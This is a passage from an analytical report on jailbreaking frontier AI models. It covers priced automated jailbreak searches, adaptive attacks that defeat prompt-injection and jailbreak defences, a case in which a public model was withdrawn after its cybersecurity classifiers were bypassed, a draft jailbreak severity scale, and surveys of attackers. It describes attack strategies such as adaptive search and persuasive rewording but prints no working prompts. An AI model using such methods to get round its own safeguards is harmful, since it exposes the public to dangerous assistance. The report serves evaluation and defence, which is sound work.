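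None of these tests is good evidence that a model has no universal jailbreaks left. AISI found one in every system it reported on up to 2025 and in both of the later OpenAI models for which it has jailbreak results. The four firms found none in Astra, which is encouraging, but OpenAI's staff found new ones there before launch.

Making jailbreaks take longer to find is still useful. AISI expects that a novice would need far more time than its experts to develop a similar attack, and many people would give up. That protection disappears if an expert publishes a working jailbreak and the developer is slow to block it.

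The delay can also give society time to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, during which governments and companies can strengthen their defences. In 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so even a hosted model that nobody could jailbreak would delay attackers' access to a given ability by only about that long, if the gap stayed the same.

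## Automated attacks priced in money and computing

Because a program can try thousands of jailbreaks on a model and the developer charges a known fee for each attempt, researchers can express the difficulty of breaking the model as a price. They run a fixed pool of techniques and divide the total bill by the number that work reliably.

### FAR.AI's comparison

FAR.AI used this method in July 2026 to compare the flagship models of four companies. Timm and colleagues used a program to randomly combine their building blocks into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. Candidates that did well in two short trials were tested on a domain's full set of requests, and those that reached the 75% threshold counted as universal jailbreaks.

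Half of the requests openly stated a harmful purpose. The other half were technical, and outside experts checked that they would still be dangerous if the user gave no purpose, since an attacker can easily leave it out. One experienced red-teamer also chose a second pool of 500 combinations by hand.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
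|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The averages imply total costs of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's average is based on only 18 successes, so chance alone could put it anywhere between about $180 and $440. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 18 successes and none.

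FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions, though its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the conditions as identical. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and set a lower limit on the length of its replies. It also ran the first round against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning. That setting should, if anything, have made them easier to break.

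The estimated cost of jailbreaking a model on a given subject depends on how it is calculated. The announcement gives $24 for a universal cybersecurity jailbreak in Grok 4.5, which appears to be the simple average. In the full report, Timm and colleagues put the cost at $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before confirming one, and at $954 without screening. A price is therefore informative only when compared with others calculated the same way.

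The full report doesn't support the announcement's further claim that the $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Grok's developer had strengthened the model against biological jailbreaks, as the expert's pool contained ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. However, the automated graders missed a third of the biological jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised, so a few may have gone unnoticed.

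All these prices cover only the search for a jailbreak, not the questions the attacker wants answered. They also don't reflect how much damage the answers could do. Because the graders didn't check accuracy, a jailbreak that produces convincing nonsense costs as much to find as one that produces a working procedure.

### Pricing a search that finds nothing

Timm and colleagues had no successful attacks from which to calculate a cost per success for the two unbroken models, so they estimate a minimum cost with a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If three in every 1,000 candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working candidates only about 5% of the time. Finding none in a random sample of 1,000 therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than three in 1,000 work. At that rate, someone picking candidates at random would have to test more than 333 on average to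 find one that works.

The dollar figure for this limit is less exact than it looks. The formula uses each model's own price per attempt, yet the report gives the same $14,200 for both unbroken models in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. The figure also barely depends on the attacker's method. Screening each candidate on one request cuts the typical estimate for Grok from $925 to $129, but the minimum for the unbroken models only from $14,200 to $13,900. It is probably better to read the $14,200 as a sign that a test of this size did not break either model than as the price of breaking one.

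The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so even with a success rate below three in 1,000, as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks could exist.

The minimum also applies only to an attacker who searches as FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them across the whole pool would have cost too much, though they note that such an attack is affordable for a handful of requests. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack beat classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, with a few hundred dollars in queries against each. But the attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans, and both companies have since added protections.

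### What an expert adds

The expert's choices worked far more often than random ones. About 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain, and 46% were for Gemini in at least one domain. Random search takes about 16 candidates per success on Grok and 56 on Gemini, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 from the expert's pool. The expert's success rate was therefore 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini. The raw counts of successes understate this difference because the expert's pool was half the size of the random one.

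The expert had not tailored the pool to any model. Much of the advantage came from concentrating on a few effective techniques and dropping those that add nothing or make an attack worse. The expert and random search did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert achieved nothing against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Expertise may not save an attacker money on a weak model. If a random search of Grok costs $58, an hour of an expert's time probably costs more than the queries it would save.

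### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has turned its test into a pass-fail standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if nobody can use the listed techniques, or easily discovered combinations of them, to get reliable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. All the defences a developer needs to meet the standard are publicly described, and other companies already use them, so failing is fairly strong evidence of neglect. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't show that a model is secure. Before publication, they gave the developers an unredacted report to let them correct errors and improve their safeguards.

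The order of the models may already have changed. F5, a security company, ranks models on its own index, which uses different tests. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's result. The more recent table in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, also from F5, has Grok 4.7 High in third place, above Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

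If F5's index is reliable, SpaceXAI closed most of the gap within a few months. That would be possible if the company only had to add defences that its competitors already used. But a developer can also improve its ranking by training its model on the kinds of attack the index includes, without making the model much harder to break in other ways.

### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how large that difference can be. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and ten to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or calendar entry.

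In the group's automated adaptive attacks, a program proposed text, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the text. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including 98% and 100% against the two meant to stop jailbreaks.

The table shows some of the prompt-injection results. Each figure is the share of simulated office tasks in which the attack succeeded.

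| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking the trusted text (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request (Prompt Sandwiching) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| A filter (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Running the task twice and comparing (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

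The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly against it on that model. Testing with the fixed attack would also have hidden the benefit of Spotlighting, which cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%.

PIGuard was the strongest of these defences on Gemini. Adding it raised the median number of queries before a successful attack from 13 to 46, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%.

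Defences look too strong in tests like the fixed one because their designers have usually seen the old attacks and often train on them. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new attacks. A defence that blocks 1,000 old attacks will probably block nearly all attacks from the same source, but an attacker who knows this will try other kinds of attack.

Commercial models show the same pattern. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for resisting two collections of known jailbreaks and one adaptive attack. Grok 4 scored about 97 and 100 on the known jailbreaks but 23 on the adaptive attack, and Gemini 3 scored 95, 96 and 20. Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three. Fewer than five points separated these models on the first collection, but Claude scored 76 points higher than Gemini on the adaptive attack.

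Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended models. At least one person succeeded in each of the 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all.

Much of the human advantage came from the number of people attacking. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The program also ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have helped it considerably. An automated attacker of 2025 was therefore about as good as a capable individual, and anyone with enough money can run many copies of it.

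### The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The June 2026 study that counted 620 harmful completions from Fable 5 compared fixed and adaptive attacks on some of the best-defended models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) extends the comparison to the newer Fable 5.1. These are the shares of attempts that produced a confirmed harmful answer.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
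|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, despite nearly 47,000 attempts against each of the two older models. Adaptive search succeeded much more often, usually quickly. Against both Fable models, about half of its successes came at the first of three steps.

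Adaptive search succeeded less often on Fable 5 largely because the model left more attempts unanswered. When the models replied, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8. Not answering still protects against misuse, but a developer can increase that protection simply by blocking more requests, which makes the model less useful to ordinary users. By contrast, Fable 5 resisted persuasive rewording much better than the other two models even when it replied.

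Only six of Fable 5's 620 harmful completions concerned cybersecurity, compared with 289 of Opus 4.8's 1,315. This suggests that the unusually strict cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic had added to Fable 5 made a real difference in that area, which is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal cybersecurity jailbreak in the model.

Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor against both kinds of attack Franco ran, so a newer version isn't necessarily harder to break. The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model for the later tests. He also didn't simulate the output filters and monitoring around a deployed product, which would probably lower all of these rates.

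Franco doesn't give a price per jailbreak, but he abandoned a second kind of adaptive attack on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive to run across the whole set of requests. An attacker who wants only one answer would spend much less.

### Whether automation favours attackers

Better AI models could make attacks cheaper by writing more effective ones, but nobody seems to have isolated this effect. Franco switched attacking models, but the target changed at the same time, so the results don't show how much the new attacker mattered. OpenAI's claim that its newer attack tools are more efficient is more direct evidence, but the company doesn't say by how much.

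Attackers don't need the best models. Franco attacked with uncensored open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on his institute's machines. Someone running such models pays for electricity and hardware but doesn't have to get past another company's safeguards first.

Automated attacks on weakly defended models already cost so little that the price can't fall much further. AInauten describes the Adversarial Cost to Exploit benchmark, which measures how much an automated attacker must spend to make an AI agent misbehave. Among six inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost an average of $10.21 to break, GPT-5.4 Nano cost $1.15, and the other four cost less than a dollar each. Cheaper attacks would matter more for models like Fable 5, for which the current price of an attack is unknown.

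Developers can use the same tools. At public prices, SpaceXAI could have run FAR.AI's whole random search on Grok 4.5 before release for about $3,700 and found all 63 jailbreaks. A developer can also get more out of the search than an attacker, because it can use all the jailbreaks to train the model and its classifiers. When old techniques can break a model this cheaply, its developer most likely either didn't look for the jailbreaks or chose not to fix them.

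Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has become more hopeful about defence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as "until recently fairly bearish" about the chances of stopping people who want to use AI for harm. He and a colleague think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but their *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. Developers may therefore miss some of the benefit of outsiders' automated searches.

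Automation helps defenders less against new attacks than against known ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train models on examples of earlier attacks, and adaptive attacks beat each at least 96% of the time. In image recognition, where researchers have worked on the problem for longer, such training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned. Generating these attacks takes far more computing than reusing stored ones. Even a large search can miss weaknesses that people find quickly, as OpenAI's 700,000-hour search of GPT-5.6 did.

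## Case report: Claude Fable 5, withdrawn three days after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and cut off all users' access to it that Friday night. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of the model's safeguards, and the US government had intervened. Anthropic, officials and several outsiders have given differing accounts of how serious the finding was.

### Testing before release

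Anthropic made two products from one underlying model. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on rival AI systems. When one of these classifiers blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

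Anthropic took these precautions because it considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, and it set its widest safety margin so far. The day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

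Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total red teaming the model. None of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

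AISI did find a jailbreak, however. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the same system card as reporting that AISI needed only hours to develop one that worked for a single exchange. Within days, AISI had extended it to longer, multi-step tasks. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request it worked on, so it may have fallen well short of universal. But the thousands of hours alone give too favourable an impression of the safeguards.

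### Pliny's claim

Pliny the Liberator announced soon after the release that he had broken Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Anthropic replied that he had only got the model to stop refusing, which people can do with nearly every language model, and had not bypassed the separate classifiers. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

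The claim that answers came from another model is plausible, because Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 produced those answers, the classifiers had worked. But SecurityWeek quotes no outside expert on the content of the screenshots, so the judgement that it was harmless is Anthropic's own. The internal instructions matter less, since Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

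### Amazon's report and the government's order

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the report from Amazon's researchers reached the administration two days after the release, and at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. This table lists the main events in US Eastern Time.

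| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon calls officials about its researchers' report |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
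| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon has said little about its part. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, though a source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model.

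The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company, so Anthropic probably knew of the matter before it was given the 90-minute deadline.

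The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users. CNAS calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

Amazon's researchers had a result by Thursday night, within about two and a half days of release, so the three days between release and withdrawal don't measure how long it took to break the model. The number of hours they had worked and attempts they had made is unknown. Amazon also belonged to Project Glasswing, so some of its staff may already have known the underlying model well. The case is famous because of the government's reaction, which makes it a poor guide to how long a typical model withstands attack.

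### How serious the finding was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws. Its fuller account of 30 June mentioned the exploit code.

That code doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor, because Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and the classifiers should have blocked it. Anthropic says a minor jailbreak can sometimes let through ambiguous requests as well as harmless ones, but a small part of what Amazon obtained seems to lie beyond the safety margin.

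Anthropic's best argument is that Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her, but she has long experience judging such findings. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the bypass as minor at most, though it is based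 on very limited knowledge of the details.

These comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, though, and those were easy enough that models of very different ability could find them. Someone using the same bypass on more difficult software might have found flaws that Kimi K2.7 would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the underlying model's unique abilities, but the tests it describes don't show whether the technique could have.

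Officials seem to have been more worried about the model than about the particular flaws. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. On that view, any flaw in the safeguards between the public and Mythos is serious, even if the first person to exploit it gets nothing valuable.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but The Executive Brief notes that the evidence for this was unclear. If the suspicion was correct, it would help to explain the hurry, but it wouldn't show that the group had gained anything it couldn't get from a weaker model.

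Anthropic is probably right about what Amazon obtained. It is still unclear how much more the same method could have obtained. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the method, so that decision doesn't resolve the question.

### The cost of a narrow finding

Fable 5 was available for a little over three days, then unavailable for nearly three weeks. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people and warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but AISI's test results support it. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, which is far more serious than a narrow one, in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

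The effects spread to other companies. An official told Axios that future models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Techzine suggests that the episode led OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with testing.

Another developer might have had less conflict with the government. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That history may have made both sides less willing to compromise. The case is good evidence that a narrow finding can have very serious consequences within days, but it doesn't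 show that this usually happens.

A developer can't protect itself from this kind of loss by searching only for universal jailbreaks. Amazon's finding did not contradict the claim about universal jailbreaks that came from thousands of hours of testing, and Anthropic had told the public to expect findings of this kind. But neither the company nor the government had an agreed way to decide how much such a finding mattered.

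### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

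The company completed this work within the 18 days between the order and the lifting of the controls, but it doesn't say how much of that time it spent on the classifier and how much on reviewing the evidence or negotiating. The 99% figure, like the 0% that OpenAI reported after repairing GPT-5.6, describes an attack that the engineers had already studied. A new technique might succeed much more often.

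Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a small increase could affect many people. If programmers sent a million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every 200, the weaker model would answer 5,000 more harmless requests a day.

If Anthropic's account of the finding is correct, the repair made Fable 5 less useful to programmers and did very little to hinder attackers, although it helped get the model back online. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but Anthropic had found that other public models could identify the flaws without any bypass.

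Anthropic later changed its policy on this kind of work. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, the new model lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Its classifiers also mistakenly block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Less than three months after the withdrawal, Anthropic was letting a model with stronger cybersecurity abilities do much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. Anthropic still aims to block other risky work, such as writing exploits.

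### A scale for severity

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the seriousness of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. *Breadth* is the number of targets and kinds of attack it works for. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

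A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy or widely known it is. For any other jailbreak, assessors can raise the total score but not lower it. They might raise it if the model had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A harmless, tutorial-style example of a common database attack rates CJS-0.

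Amazon's finding shows how much depends on capability gain. The ratings below are illustrative and are not Anthropic's. The middle column is based on Anthropic's account, and the right-hand column is based on a hypothetical case in which the same bypass also revealed flaws that no other available tool could find.

| Measure | If weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed | If the bypass could reveal flaws that other tools miss |
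|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | Low to moderate, with several flaws but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Moderate, because the requests were simple but the attacker would still have to build most of the attack |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High, because the requests resembled ordinary work |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

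Moussouris was reassured that the researchers had asked ordinary questions. On this scale, ordinary questions would make the jailbreak more serious if the answers gave attackers any real advantage, because almost anyone could have asked them. Anthropic and the government could therefore have agreed on every detail of Amazon's report and still rated the jailbreak very differently if they disagreed about what the model would do with harder software.

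A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been very serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes ratings from different years hard to compare. A falling average could mean that safeguards had improved or only that ordinary tools had improved.

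CNAS had proposed a similar scale four days before Anthropic announced its own. Like Anthropic's, it considers breadth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks and how many people can use it. Its fourth measure is depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 became much more useful when it progressed from single exchanges to long tasks. CNAS's scale would record that change directly, while Anthropic's could only reflect it through the other scores.

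Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with the scoring system that security teams have used for software flaws for two decades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but they object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, since a developer has good reason to understate them. Anthropic, for example, wrote its draft just after a dispute over one finding, and by the company's account of the facts, that finding gets the lowest possible rating. An independent assessor could use the same four measures without that conflict of interest.

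When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic said nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for it, and FAR.AI's search in July didn't find one either. In early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave named GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest model with a universal jailbreak and mentioned only an "alleged narrow" one for Fable 5. On the day it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is a weaker claim than the one about Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak that was hard to find and use might not rate as critical.

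## Surveys and market data: do prominent models draw more skilled attackers?

Well-known AI models almost certainly draw more attackers than obscure ones, but there is no good evidence that those attackers are more skilled on average. However, developers of well-known models may also spend more on defence, which would make those models harder to break.

The time it takes to break a model can't separate these effects. The table uses invented figures. In it, each attacker works two hours a day, and an attacker with a skill of 10 finds jailbreaks ten times as fast as an ordinary one.

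| | Attackers | Skill | Hours an ordinary attacker needs on average | Average days to a first break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure model | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Prominent model with more attackers | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Prominent model with better attackers | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Prominent model with more and better attackers, and stronger defences | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Prominent model with more attackers and stronger defences | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 50 |

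Someone who knew only that a prominent model had lasted five days couldn't tell which of three rows applied. In the last row, the model has ten times as many attackers as the obscure one but is ten times as hard to break, so both last the same length of time.

### The best member of a large crowd

A larger crowd usually has a better best member, even if its average skill is no higher. If skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of n people is expected to be this many standard deviations above the mean:

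n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of people at skill level x, and Φ(x) is the share of people below it. Φ(x)^(n−1) is therefore the chance that the other n − 1 people are all less skilled than x. The formula multiplies by n because any of the n people could be the best. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version, which also covers the second best, the third best and so on.

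For ten people the answer is 1.54, according to a University of Washington table. For larger groups, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which is about 2.5 for 100 people, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

If an average attacker needs 1,000 hours to jailbreak a model and each standard deviation of skill halves that time, an attacker as skilled as the expected best of ten would need about 340 hours. That falls to about 106 hours for the expected best of 1,000 and 34 hours for the expected best of a million. The gains shrink as the crowd grows, but they are large enough to matter.

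A big crowd can also make up for a lack of specialists. If ten professionals attack an obscure model, and their skill has the same spread as the public's but an average two standard deviations higher, the best of them should be about 3.5 standard deviations above the public's mean, only slightly better than the best of 1,000 ordinary people. A brilliant attacker breaking a famous model is therefore weak evidence that fame attracts brilliant attackers, because a large enough random crowd would probably have included someone almost as good.

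### What people who jailbreak models say about it

Many ordinary chatbot users try to get past refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 231 had deliberately tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. If the 906 were typical of weekly users, about one in eleven UK adults had done this.

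The 231 people could give more than one reason, and about half gave each of these three: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits, and wanting specific information. One was writing a book with the chatbot's help and mentioned a gory scene. The survey defined jailbreaking very broadly, and most of these people would probably be no threat to a well-defended model.

In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 93% of the 906 respondents used ChatGPT and only 21% used Google's Gemini. ChatGPT therefore probably received most of the jailbreak attempts, though Grosse and Ebert didn't ask which chatbot people had tried to jailbreak. A popular model gets more attackers because more people are using it when it refuses something. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried jailbreaking, but no characteristic reliably predicted it in the regression analysis.

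Interviews with more committed attackers give a fuller picture of their motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They started with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

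Most of them attacked models in their own time because they were curious or found it fun, and many also worried about the harm that untested models could do. Many mentioned social credit, including one whose post had reached about 100,000 people. Money mattered to the few who did this professionally and to some who hoped to. One said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

Several of these motives give attackers a reason to choose prominent models. A post about breaking ChatGPT will interest many more people than one about a model that few people use. One interviewee wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his company's models under control. But fame attracts beginners for the same reasons, so it could just as easily lower attackers' average skill as raise it.

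Skill and time both affect an attacker's chance of success. Inie and colleagues describe an earlier study of 92 people in which users without computing expertise could jailbreak models, but those who rated their jailbreaking knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. Most of the amateurs Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. The four most complete universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's later bounties took an average of 27 hours each, so even a talented amateur who gave up after an afternoon would have been unlikely to find one.

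These interviews reveal very little about criminals. Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The interviews also predate most of the cash prizes for jailbreaks.

Prizes have since grown, but some of the best-known attackers seem to care more about other things. Pliny the Liberator turned down Anthropic's challenge, according to Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). He helps lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency". Valen Tagliabue, who has done well in jailbreaking contests and worked with AI developers, says he mainly wants to make the systems safer. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek article based on a Guardian report, describes him as a student of psychology and cognitive science who specialises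 in emotional manipulation. People like him could be excellent jailbreakers without appearing on any list of skilled hackers.

Some people may enter bounties for free access to a model. When Anthropic counted requests in its later bounties, it included only users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked, to exclude those who might be using the programme for something other than red teaming.

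Red teaming has also become a job, and employees and contractors usually attack whichever model their employer or client wants tested. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to the field in China, including in-house testers, outsourced testers and university researchers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that researchers' reasons for taking up the work included gaps in existing methods, the requirements of EU law and earlier competitions. Developers of prominent models can afford to hire more red teamers, so a prominent model may well draw more skilled attackers before its release, when they are working for the developer.

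### How bug hunters choose their targets

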